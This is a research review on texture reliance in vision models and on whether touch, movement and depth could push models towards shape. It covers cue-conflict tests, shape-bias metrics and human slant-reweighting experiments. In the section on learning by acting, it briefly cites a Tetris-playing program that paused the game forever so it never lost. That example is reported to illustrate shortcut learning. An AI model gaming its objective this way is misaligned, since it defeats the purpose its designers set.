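# Multisensory and embodied learning as a remedy for texture reliance in vision models

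## What texture reliance is, and why touch and movement might reduce it

Texture reliance is the tendency of an image-recognition model to identify an object by its surface pattern, where people go by its shape. The usual example is a picture of a cat with its outline and face intact but elephant skin in place of fur. People call it a cat. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave the picture to ResNet-50, a neural network widely used as a reference point. Its first answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%. The next two, indri (a lemur) and black swan, took up almost all of the remaining probability. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the network's first answer was "tabby cat".

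Such models learn from labelled still photographs. A child who learns what a cat is also strokes it, walks round it and watches it jump off a chair. One hypothesis is that such experience would teach a model to discount misleading patterns. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, cite George Berkeley's 1709 argument that touch educates vision. Among the possible reasons why people need less data than machines to learn to recognise distorted objects, they include that human experience is continuous, first-person and multisensory.

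### The cue-conflict experiment

The 2018 experiment addressed a disagreement about convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the dominant image models of the time. On the common account, a CNN combines edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Some findings sat badly with that: CNNs could still classify pictures with scrambled shapes, and they did poorly on sketches. Silhouettes and edge drawings look like the obvious test, and Geirhos and colleagues found that networks did much worse on them than people. But such pictures are also unlike anything in the training photographs, so the failure could come from unfamiliarity alone. (Greyscale photographs caused no trouble, which suggests that colour was not the missing ingredient.)

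The team therefore made cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one object class and the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, both spread evenly over sixteen classes. These were five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). An animal's texture was typically its skin or fur. Bottles have no comparable surface, so their texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. The team then combined objects with textures using style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one image with the surface appearance of another. They made five images for every pairing of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in total, and left out of the analysis those where the two classes matched.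 All four networks in the study had already classified every source photograph correctly, so they were able to recognize both cues.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second. A burst of visual noise followed, to cut short any further processing, and they had a second and a half to click on one of sixteen icons. The instructions favoured neither cue and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 fine-grained labels of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which the networks had trained, to the same sixteen classes. The score is the shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

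$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The other networks scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet). Ten more people, told to ignore shape and report the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. The difference between people and networks was smaller when the researchers cut silhouettes out of texture pictures, so its size depends partly on how the conflicting images are made.

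Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match either the shape or the texture, so it omits every answer that matches neither. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 that gave the shape class for 11.7% of the images and the texture class for 48.4%. Its shape bias is 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, which excludes about 40% of its answers. Later work, including *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), also questions how clearly the images present each cue.

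These scores describe older models. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that some newer networks had a stronger shape bias but were still well short of people. One of them was CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (May 2026), Cutler, Baumel and colleagues found that people still named retextured objects by shape much better than any network they tested. But those networks used designs from 2015 to 2021, so the result is weak evidence about the newest models.

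### Why training on photographs favours texture

A texture shortcut is the use of a surface pattern that predicts the label in the training images but fails when objects don't have their usual texture. This can happen even in unedited photographs, since a hairless cat, for example, has wrinkled skin rather like an elephant's.

Vision models rely on texture partly because it is local. Almost any small patch of an elephant shows elephant skin, whereas the outline exists only across the whole animal. BagNets, networks that can use only small squares of an image and cannot compare distant parts, provide evidence that such patches are enough for classification. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet restricted to squares of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct ImageNet label among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 86.4%, against 92.9% for an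 unrestricted ResNet-50. The full images measure 224 by 224 pixels, so a 9-by-9 square is too small to contain the outline of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues ask why a CNN should "learn much else" if textures are sufficient.

The fact that texture is sufficient to predict the label does not explain why a network would use it when shape predicts the label as well or better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial data from two hidden features. The "core" feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the "shortcut" feature somewhat less often, but the researchers could amplify the shortcut in the input. They measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut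 than the statistically best classifier would. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature, the networks relied on it too much. Linear models showed almost none of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it worse.

The same thing happened with simple pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the larger object influenced the network even when its colour was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues suppose that textures and backgrounds are also highly available because they cover many pixels. That is plausible, but the circles and squares had no texture, so these pictures could not test it.

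Ordinary training does not correct the preference for texture. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network can learn to tell classes apart using any feature that separates them in the training data, without learning what a typical member looks like. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Test images from the same source as the training images contain the same shortcut, so a high test score does not reveal the problem. In the paper's toy example, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. A small network learned the positions and passed the usual test, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved.

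CNNs can learn shape. Hermann and colleagues showed this by training them to label the shape in images whose shape and texture conflicted. On large letters composed of small copies of another letter, the networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples. The researchers attributed texture reliance mostly to the training data, including random cropping, a routine step that cuts out part of each photograph (sometimes as little as 8%) and enlarges it. In a photograph of an animal, such a crop often removes the outline and leaves the fur. Using central crops instead raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%, and training on restyled photographs, whose textures no longer predict the label, raises it much further.

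### The argument from touch and movement

If models can learn to predict labels without relying much on shape, one remedy is to train them on a task where shape matters more. A model could learn to label a patterned mug from its pattern if the training photographs allow it. But whether a hand closes on the handle depends on the handle's position, thickness and direction, not on the pattern. Geometry also determines when the handle disappears behind the mug as the viewer steps to the left. A model trained to predict such outcomes cannot reduce its error using surface pattern alone, so the training should push it towards features that represent shape. Its texture reliance falls if it also uses those features to name objects.

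Grounding means tying a model's visual representations to signals from outside the image, such as touch, sound, depth, movement or the results of action. Embodied experience is a narrower term for data gathered by a body that moves through a world and whose movements determine what it senses next. A model that learns from someone else's video and depth recordings has grounding without embodied experience, because its actions don't change the next frame.

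In a related argument about people, Scorolli and Borghi (2015), in *Square bananas, blue horses*, argue that colour is only a visual property, while shape involves vision, touch and the motor system and bears directly on action. When they asked students to sort altered pictures into fruit and animals, changes of shape impaired performance, more so for fruit, and changes of colour did not matter for animals. This only weakly supports the claim about texture. Independent raters had judged the shape changes to be larger than the colour changes (65 against 42 on a 100-point scale), which could explain some of the difference. Colour is also a poor stand-in for texture, because people can feel fur, wrinkles and grain but not colour. Touch would reveal that a printed pattern is flat, but real elephant skin has a distinctive feel, and a model could learn to rely on that too.

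The most explicit machine version is Monty, which Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested on 77 simulated household objects in *Thousand-Brains Systems*. Monty's sensor covers only a small patch at a time. As it moves over an object, the system records what it senses at each point in a three-dimensional coordinate frame, and it later recognises objects by matching new patches and movements against those stored models. Its representations emphasise overall shape, but it is hard to say how much of this comes from movement, because the sensor also supplies depth and the designers deliberately gave surface geometry more weight than colour in recognition. They reasoned that shape defines an object and colour merely goes along with it. Monty therefore demonstrates that a moving sensor can build shape models, but not whether a learner without that built-in weighting would also prioritise shape.

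Researchers have tested several versions of the hypothesis, which rely on different mechanisms. Adding another sense gives the model a second estimate of shape to check against the visual one. In the simulations in *From Sensory Signals to Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations*, for instance, a model of sight and touch formed the same description of an object whether it viewed the object, grasped it or did both.

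Movement gives a learner many views of an object, along with the knowledge that they all show the same object. *Object exploration facilitates 4-month-olds' mental rotation performance* describes an experiment in which five-month-olds recognised an object in a new orientation only if they had already seen it from several sides. *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception* reports that toddlers produce such views themselves by turning an object around its longest axis while holding that axis horizontal or vertical. However, an animal's skin moves with it, so a model could still use texture to match different views of the animal.

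Depth signals convey geometry more directly, since they give the distance to each part of a surface. Language is a useful comparison because it requires no body. A caption may mention a trunk or a handle, but a model can predict the word "elephant" from skin texture as easily in a caption as in a label. The last approach is to have the model act and learn from the consequences, as when a robot misjudges a handle and drops the mug. This is about as close as training comes to penalising the wrong cue, but a model that learns by acting can still find shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was meant to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

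Young children, who have had all of these kinds of experience, already go by shape. Huber and colleagues showed cue-conflict images to children aged 4 to 15. Those aged 4 to 6 had a shape bias of 88%, and scores across all ages reached about 97%. This fits the hypothesis, but it also fits others. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* describes an account in which children learn from their first nouns that things with the same name tend to have the same shape, so the bias would come from language. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) found that people learning to classify unfamiliar objects attended to shape even when another feature was the better guide. They suggest that the human bias may reflect constraints of the visual and cognitive system more than the statistics of experience. But their participants had handled objects all their lives,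 so the constraint could itself be learned.

### From learning geometry to naming by it

The argument does not show that learning geometry changes how a model names objects. A model may learn geometry, use it to grasp objects or predict the next view, and still name them by their texture. Training on grasps penalises errors about handles, but it does not change a naming rule that already works on the training photographs.

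Ordinary networks also contain shape information that has little influence on their answers. Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 after training on ImageNet, then trained simple classifiers to read either the shape class or the texture class of cue-conflict images from the networks' internal activity. Guessing would give 6.25% for either. From AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers recovered shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6%. From ResNet-50's late layers, they recovered shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9%. Yet shape bias was only 37.5% for AlexNet and 28.4% for ResNet-50. Some of the shape information disappeared in the final stages that lead to the label. A touch or depth signal that only added shape information to the network might therefore change its answers very little. Better grasping or depth estimates are also not, by themselves, evidence that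 texture reliance has fallen.

Some evidence suggests that changing the training task may affect how networks later classify objects. In the same study, networks first learned to tell whether a picture was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The researchers then froze the convolutional layers and trained only the later ones on the usual ImageNet labels. Shape bias was 47.0% for AlexNet and 32.3% for ResNet-50, compared with 29.8% and 21.9% when the networks were trained on labels throughout. Hermann and colleagues suggest that textures that look alike at every angle don't help a network judge rotation. The result fits the causal argument that networks rely less on texture when it is less useful for their training task. However, the experiment didn't involve touch or movement, and both networks still gave more texture answers than shape answers.

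A lower texture bias does not necessarily mean that a network has worked out an object's solid form. Cutler and colleagues gave 3D models of objects the wrong textures and rendered them with and without shading and shadows. Shading reduced the networks' texture bias, but they gained most from it at familiar angles. People benefited mainly at unusual angles, where they have to infer the form because the outline is less informative. The researchers conclude that the networks treat shading as another surface cue. The networks' lack of practice with unusual angles may explain part of the difference, since photographers mostly choose familiar ones.

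## What texture and shape tests measure

Two models can have the same shape bias even if one recognises the shape in twice as many images. Suppose both classify 1,200 cue-conflict images. Model A gives the shape class for 600 of them and the texture class for 200, while model B gives the shape class for 300 and the texture class for 100. Shape bias is the proportion of shape answers among only the answers that match the shape or the texture, so both models score 75%. But A recognised the shape in half of the images and B in a quarter, and B gave an unrelated answer for 800. Touch training that raised a model from B's results to A's would leave its shape bias unchanged.

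The score can also rise while shape recognition gets worse. If further training left A with 500 shape answers and 50 texture answers, its shape bias would go up to 91%, although it would recognise 100 fewer shapes. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, use a corrected score that also takes account of how many shapes the model recognises:

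$$\text{corrected score} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}} \times \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{all images}}}$$

This score separates A (0.61) from B (0.43), but the decline in the retrained A, which scores 0.62, is visible only in the separate counts of shape and texture answers.

Results also depend on which labels count. The original experiment counted only labels from its sixteen classes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* gives the example of a network whose first three answers are rabbit, cat and dog. If only cat and dog count, the network gets credit for "cat" even though its first answer was rabbit. With all labels allowed, the CNNs in that study named the shape in 4% of the original conflict images on average, and the texture in 21%. With the restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%.

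### Texture in the background

Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, objected that this exaggerates the texture and obscures the outline. They faded the background of the original images to white in steps and measured how the networks' preferences changed.

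They also replaced naming with a comparison used in research on children. For each image, they picked a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture, then checked which of the two had an internal representation in the network closer to that of the first. Every comparison produces either a shape choice or a texture choice, so the method discards no answers. With the background texture intact, ResNet-50 chose shape only 2% of the time. On a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. CLIP and another vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other) chose shape 70% to 80% of the time. So did a network trained on video from a camera on one child's head, so the child's footage gave no obvious advantage here.

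The comparison has a weakness, because the shape partner came from the same photograph and so had an identical outline in the same place. Even ResNet-50s with random weights favoured shape, probably because so many pixels overlapped. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and the trained networks still chose shape more often than chance. They chose it less often when both shapes and textures were unfamiliar, and some networks preferred texture when the objects were large. The effect of the background itself seems solid, since the ordinary naming test gave a similar pattern for the networks trained on labels.

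Doshi and colleagues repeated the test on 86 networks using object-masked images, which keep the conflicting texture only inside the object's outline. The corrected scores rose consistently and substantially. Masking raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on restyled photographs, a well-known remedy for texture reliance, had raised other networks' scores on the original images.

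People saw the same repainted backgrounds and still scored 95.9%, so the background doesn't explain why they differ from networks. Masking both removes texture and marks exactly where the object ends, so some of the networks' apparent texture bias could be a failure to separate the object from its surroundings. Tartaglini and colleagues mention this possibility.

### Shape and texture in separate images

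A conflict image is an unfair test if either cue is illegible. In March 2026, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* introduced REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark that avoids this problem by showing one cue at a time. Its 6,000 source pictures cover twenty classes, ten chosen for their distinctive shapes, such as clock and hourglass, and ten for their distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. To make a shape image, the researchers blurred the inside of the object and drew its remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from the object's interior, away from its edges, and rearranged them.

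The researchers then measured how consistently people identified the cues, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For shape, agreement was 0.98 on the new images and 0.73 on the original conflict images. For texture, it was 0.80 on the new images and 0.29 on the originals. People also correctly identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures in the new images, compared with 78% and 42% in the originals.

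The low figure for the original textures also affects the human benchmark. People may have given so many shape answers in 2018 partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. That would also help explain why people still tended towards shape when told to report the texture. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new set, though, because raters of the original images had to name two classes in one picture, and the researchers had chosen new classes that they judged easy to tell apart. When they tried less distinctive classes, the expected effects of different training methods mostly disappeared.

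For networks, REFINED-BIAS replaces the ratio with two separate scores. Shape sensitivity depends on how high the correct label stands in the network's ranking of all its labels:

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of shape images and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image $i$. An image scores 1 if its correct label ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way on the texture images. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. The BagNet that uses only 9-by-9-pixel squares scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected for a network that cannot detect outlines.

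The separate scores show that the problem in the worked example occurs in real networks. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small image changes calculated to cause errors. In the most extreme case, it raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the original conflict images from 22% to 74%, but shape sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and texture sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Storing a network's numbers at lower precision had a similar effect. As precision fell, shape bias on the original test rose, while both sensitivities and ordinary accuracy declined.

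However, REFINED-BIAS contains no images in which shape and texture conflict. It measures how well a network can use each cue alone, and a network that uses both equally well might still follow texture whenever they disagree. ResNet-50 seems to be such a network, given its nearly equal sensitivities and its 22% on the original images. The argument for the benchmark's validity is also partly circular. The researchers assumed that certain training methods should increase the preference for shape, then treated higher shape scores after such training as evidence that the benchmark works. The shape images, white contours on black, are also unlike photographs. CNNs put the right label first for 46% of them, compared with 4% on the original set, but this was less than half the human accuracy.

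### Removing a cue instead of contradicting it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the 2018 conclusion. They repeat the objection about backgrounds and add that the "textures" contain shapes. For example, the bottle texture is a picture of many bottles, and the original test counts "bottle" as a texture answer even though the network may have recognised the bottles by their outlines. They also point out, as Tartaglini and colleagues had, that the icons people clicked on showed the silhouette of each class, which could have steered them towards shape. The icons probably don't fully explain people's preference for shape, since people in the REFINED-BIAS study also identified shapes far more often than textures in the original images when they had to name both.

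Burgert and colleagues distinguish between the cue a model prefers when cues conflict and the cue it relies on in ordinary pictures. To measure reliance, they took 800 photographs from sixteen classes, weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the squares, using nine large squares to disrupt the overall shape and 36 small ones to disrupt the shapes of parts as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from written class names instead of icons.

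| Accuracy kept, as % of accuracy on the unaltered pictures | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but nearly three quarters when the 36 small squares were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. The shuffling result is good evidence that ResNet-50 does more than detect texture. Each square is about 37 pixels wide, and a BagNet can classify most photographs from squares 33 pixels wide. A network that relied only on such small squares should have coped much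 better with the shuffling.

The comparison between the columns is less reliable because Burgert and colleagues did not weaken the cues equally. By their measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape. A network might do well on the smoothed pictures by using the remaining texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. The researchers acknowledge both problems and add that some networks had been trained on similarly altered pictures.

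Even a perfect version of this test would not examine the texture shortcut, because it removes texture rather than making it misleading. A network may recognise a smoothed cat and still call a cat with elephant skin an elephant. The 2018 and 2025 results are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is largely about whether "texture bias" should mean preferring texture or relying on it.

Reliance on texture is not always a fault. In the same study, networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended on texture much more than those trained on everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas often differ more in their surface patterns than in their outlines, so reducing texture use there could remove useful information. Networks for medical images tended to depend on colour, which is separate from texture. The small losses in the greyscale column likewise do not show how a network handles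 misleading texture.

### The same parts in a different arrangement

A network could recognise local shapes, such as a trunk and a large ear, without registering how they are arranged in the whole object. To test for sensitivity to arrangement, Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made of the same sixteen square pieces in different positions. The pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The pairs were made with an image generator that gradually turns noise into a picture. At each step, the generator combined the changes that would make one arrangement look more like a wolf with those that would make the other look more like an elephant.

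Because both pictures contain identical pieces, their local textures cannot distinguish them. A network gets credit only if it names both members of a pair correctly:

$$\text{Configural Shape Score} = \frac{\text{pairs with both pictures named correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

With nine animal classes, random guessing would get one pair in 81 right, or about 1.2%. A network that always answers "wolf" for certain pieces scores zero. Becoming worse at using texture cannot by itself raise a network's score. The joins between pieces might reveal the answer, but BagNets, which can detect the joins and not the whole image, scored only 1.4% to 5.5%.

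Three families of vision transformers scored highest among the 86 networks: DINOv2, trained on images without labels, and SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, trained on images and captions. The best networks came close to human performance. The largest EVA-CLIP model and a medium-sized SigLIP model both scored 77.8%, and a medium-sized DINOv2 model scored 61.1%. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of these scores. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored only 23.6%, although its ImageNet accuracy (76.4%) was slightly higher than the SigLIP model's (75.0%).

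The Configural Shape Score improved little with training methods that raise shape bias, including training on restyled photographs, adversarial training and a method that silences all but a network's most active units. Across all the networks, the score's correlation with shape bias was 0.64, so each measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The score also predicted some other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with a network's reliance on the object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for corrected shape bias.

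To find out how DINOv2 solves the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues limited which patches could exchange information. The score dropped sharply when patches in the middle layers could use only their near neighbours, but hardly changed when they could use only distant patches. This supports the view that the network relates distant parts to each other. The researchers suggest that its training encourages this, because the network must produce matching representations from a small crop and a larger view of the same picture.

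None of the leading networks learned by touching objects or moving among them, so high scores on this test do not require a body. They may not require a different kind of data either. Changing how the label-trained transformer encodes patch positions raised its score from 23.6% to between 38.9% and 52.8%. If a grounded model beat an ungrounded model with a different design, the design alone might explain the result.

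The anagrams are a limited test of texture reliance because all the animals have the same plain black paint texture, so no texture suggests a wrong class, as elephant skin does. A high score shows that a network can recognise an arrangement, but the network might still classify by texture when the texture is misleading. The first set had only 72 pairs, though a set of 1,440 gave almost identical rankings. Related tests now exist for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *GestaltBench* (2026), for example, includes animals whose shapes are visible only in the arrangement of many text symbols.

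### Shading and solid form

All of these tests use flat pictures, and most remove or distort the shading that shows an object's solid form. Cutler and colleagues restored this shading in their retextured 3D models. They rendered ten models from each of ten categories, including elephants, mugs and telephones, from twelve directions with each of 100 textures, which produced 120,000 images. A second set of the same size kept the outlines and textures but had no shading or shadows. Both sets had black backgrounds, so the texture appeared only on the object.

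Shading raised the average shape accuracy of five networks from 35% to 46% and lowered their texture answers from 27% to 19%. Their shape bias rose from 56% to 70%. This improvement is more convincing than a change in the ratio alone, because the networks recognised more shapes as well as giving fewer texture answers. Even without shading, four of the five gave more shape answers than texture answers. The standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% on the original conflict images, while a network of the same type, trained on the same photographs, had 56% on these outlines and 69% with shading, so only the test differed.

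People still did much better than the networks. In one experiment, 125 students identified 87% of shapes without shading and 92% with it. The students were told to report the shape, whereas the networks gave their usual answer. That difference cannot explain the gap. Without shading, only about 61% of the networks' answers matched either the shape or the texture, so the networks would have done worse than people even if every texture answer had been a shape answer.

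Shading helped people only at unusual angles, where it raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. At familiar angles, they identified 95% of shapes with or without it. Shading improved the networks' accuracy by 12 percentage points at familiar angles and 8 at unusual ones. A model that had learned solid form from touch or movement ought to show a pattern closer to the human one.

Cutler and colleagues then trained their best network, a vision transformer, to name these objects by shape. Its accuracy on shaded images rose from 62% to more than 95%, even when they changed only the final layer, which converts the network's features into an answer. Like the networks that Hermann and colleagues studied, this network already held much of the shape information it needed. But the test images showed the same 100 object models as the training images. The network could have learned to recognise those particular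 elephants and mugs, so the result does not show that it would name a new elephant by its shape.

### What a test of grounding must show

Showing that touch, movement or depth has reduced a model's texture reliance requires conflict images, in which the texture suggests a different class from the object's true one. Smoothed photographs, contour drawings and anagrams do not contain this conflict. On conflict images, the model should give fewer texture answers and more shape answers, rather than more unrelated ones. Clear cues and plain backgrounds would make the result easier to interpret.

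The model should also recognise more shapes in absolute terms, preferably on a second test such as the anagrams. If the claim concerns solid form, unusual viewpoints are more informative than familiar ones. The model's accuracy on ordinary photographs should not fall, and neither should its ability to recognise a texture when texture is the only cue. If either falls, the training may have damaged the model as low precision does. The model should be compared with one that has the same design, images and amount of training, but no touch, movement or depth signal.

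Model A began with 600 shape answers and 200 texture answers. Changing to 700 and 100 would be a real improvement, but it would give the model a shape bias of 87.5%, lower than the 91% it would get with 500 and 50.

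## Touch as a guide to which visual cue to trust

Experiments on slant, the angle at which a surface leans away from the viewer, provide the most direct evidence that another sense can change how much people rely on visual texture. People look at a surface whose texture indicates one slant while another visual cue indicates a different one. They then touch a real surface whose slant matches only one of the cues. After enough practice, they usually rely more on the cue that matched touch. But the change is small, and judging slant from texture is different from using texture to identify an object, as in calling a cat with elephant skin an elephant.

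### How people combine two cues to slant

When a polka-dot tablecloth slants away from the viewer, the dots towards the far edge look smaller, flatter and closer together. This gradual change is called the texture gradient, and people can judge slant from it even with one eye closed. With both eyes open, they can also use binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' views, which varies with each point's distance.

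Both cues give imprecise estimates. If someone judges the same surface many times from texture alone, the answers scatter, and the reliability of the cue is the inverse of their variance, $r = 1/\sigma^2$. If neither cue is systematically wrong and their errors are independent, the most precise way to combine them linearly is a weighted average:

$$\hat{S} = w_t S_t + w_d S_d, \qquad w_t = \frac{r_t}{r_t + r_d}, \qquad w_d = \frac{r_d}{r_t + r_d}$$

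Here $S_t$ and $S_d$ are the slants estimated from texture and disparity, and $w_t$ and $w_d$ are the cue weights. A cue weight is how much one source of information counts in a combined estimate or decision.

Suppose the texture indicates a slant of 30 degrees and the disparity 20. If the cues are equally reliable, each has a weight of 0.5 and the combined estimate is 25 degrees. If each estimate has a variance of 4, their average has a variance of 2, so it is more reliable than either alone. At a greater distance, disparities shrink and become harder to measure, whereas a texture gradient looks the same on a surface twice as large and twice as far away. If the variance of the disparity estimate rises to 16, the texture weight becomes 0.8 and the combined estimate becomes 28 degrees.

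People come close to following this rule. In *Slant from texture and disparity cues*, Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004) measured how precisely four people judged slant from texture alone and from disparity alone, at distances from 19 to 172 centimetres. They used those measurements to predict how the same people would judge slant when the two cues conflicted. The predictions were mostly right, and people relied less on disparity for distant and steeply slanted surfaces.

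The rule weights a cue by how little its estimates scatter, regardless of their accuracy. A texture that always made a surface look ten degrees too steep would therefore keep a high weight. A texture shortcut is similar, because the texture consistently predicts the label in the training photographs. Correcting either error requires information about the true answer from another source, which touch can provide for slant.

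### Feedback from the hand

In 2000, Ernst, Banks and Bülthoff tested whether touch affects which visual cue people trust. Their participants moved a hand over a surface whose felt slant agreed with either the texture or the disparity. *Reweighting visual cues by touch* (van Beers, van Mierlo and colleagues, 2011) reports that the weight of the cue that agreed with touch rose by an average of 0.09 after 240 trials.

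Van Beers and colleagues studied how quickly such changes happen. Eight people placed a cylinder flat on a table that they could see only as a virtual checkerboard. The perspective of the squares indicated one slant and the disparity indicated another, 10 degrees apart, and a motor set the real table to match one of them. If a person misjudged the slant, one edge of the cylinder touched down first. The cue that indicated the steeper slant varied at random, so always tilting the cylinder a little further would not have helped.

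Halfway through each session, the real table began to match the other cue. The weight of that cue then rose by about 0.0035 per conflict trial, or 0.18 over 52 trials. In the example above, a shift of 0.18 towards disparity would change the estimate from 25 degrees to

$$0.32 \times 30 + 0.68 \times 20 = 23.2$$

If the disparity was right, touch has removed 1.8 of the 5 degrees of error.

This is modest evidence from only eight people. The cue that competed with disparity also included more than texture, because small head movements changed the view of the checkerboard in a way that agreed with the perspective. A second experiment with a 20-degree conflict gave a similar result, but some participants seem to have recognised the conflicting tables and found the right angle by trial and error.

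It is also unclear what the participants learned. Once people have feedback, they may weight cues by their total error. The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Van Beers and colleagues give an example in which one cue is 4 degrees too high with a variance of 5, and another is 2 degrees too low with a variance of 10. Weighting by variance alone gives the first cue a weight of 0.67 and leaves the combined estimate 2 degrees too high. Minimising the mean squared error reduces that weight to 0.43 and the bias to about 0.6 degrees. Alternatively, participants may have learned how far to assume that the table was square, because it always was when touch agreed with the perspective and often was not when touch agreed with disparity.

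### Which errors change the weights

A visual cue can disagree with touch on every trial and still keep its weight. Cesanek and Domini (2019), in *Depth cue reweighting requires altered correlations with haptic feedback*, showed this with dotted, bulging virtual objects that people grasped from front to back. A motorised device behind a mirror supplied a real object of a chosen depth for the fingers to close on. The researchers measured how far the fingers opened during the reach and how strongly this depended on the depth indicated by each cue.

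In one experiment, 25 people grasped nine objects that combined three texture depths with three disparity depths. The real depth always matched either the texture or the disparity, so the other cue was useless as a guide to it. Over 99 grasps, the difference between the influence of disparity and that of texture shrank when touch agreed with texture and grew when touch agreed with disparity. Almost all of this came from changes in the influence of disparity. The influence of texture did not change significantly in either condition, so touch did not clearly make people use texture less.

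In another experiment, with 40 people, the cues always differed by 10 millimetres in the same direction. The participants compensated by adjusting how wide they opened their fingers, mostly within the first six grasps, and there was no sign that the cue weights changed during this training. The same adjustment can correct a constant error on every grasp. When a cue makes one object look too deep and the next too shallow, no single adjustment works, and the remaining way to reduce the errors is to rely on that cue less.

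Grasping errors can change what people see as well as how they grasp. In *Persistent grasping errors produce depth cue reweighting in perception*, Cesanek, Taylor and Domini (2021) made sets of objects that looked equally deep to each participant, because greater depth from texture offset smaller depth from disparity. The real objects differed in depth, so participants kept misjudging their grasps. When the depth they felt matched the depth from texture, participants whose grasping changed more also showed larger changes in a purely visual matching task afterwards.

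These results make it less likely that ordinary handling would correct a texture shortcut. An ordinary elephant has both the skin and the shape of an elephant, so touching it gives no reason to prefer one cue to the other. The psychologists had to build objects whose texture was wrong in unpredictable ways, and a robot that handled only normal mugs would rarely encounter such objects. If engineers had to make mismatched objects for the robot, seeing them might provide much of the benefit without touch, as restyled photographs do when networks train on them.

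Touch also doesn't favour shape over texture in general. Atkins (2003) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw and grasped cylinders whose texture and motion indicated different depths. When the felt depth agreed with the texture, people came to rely more on texture and less on motion.

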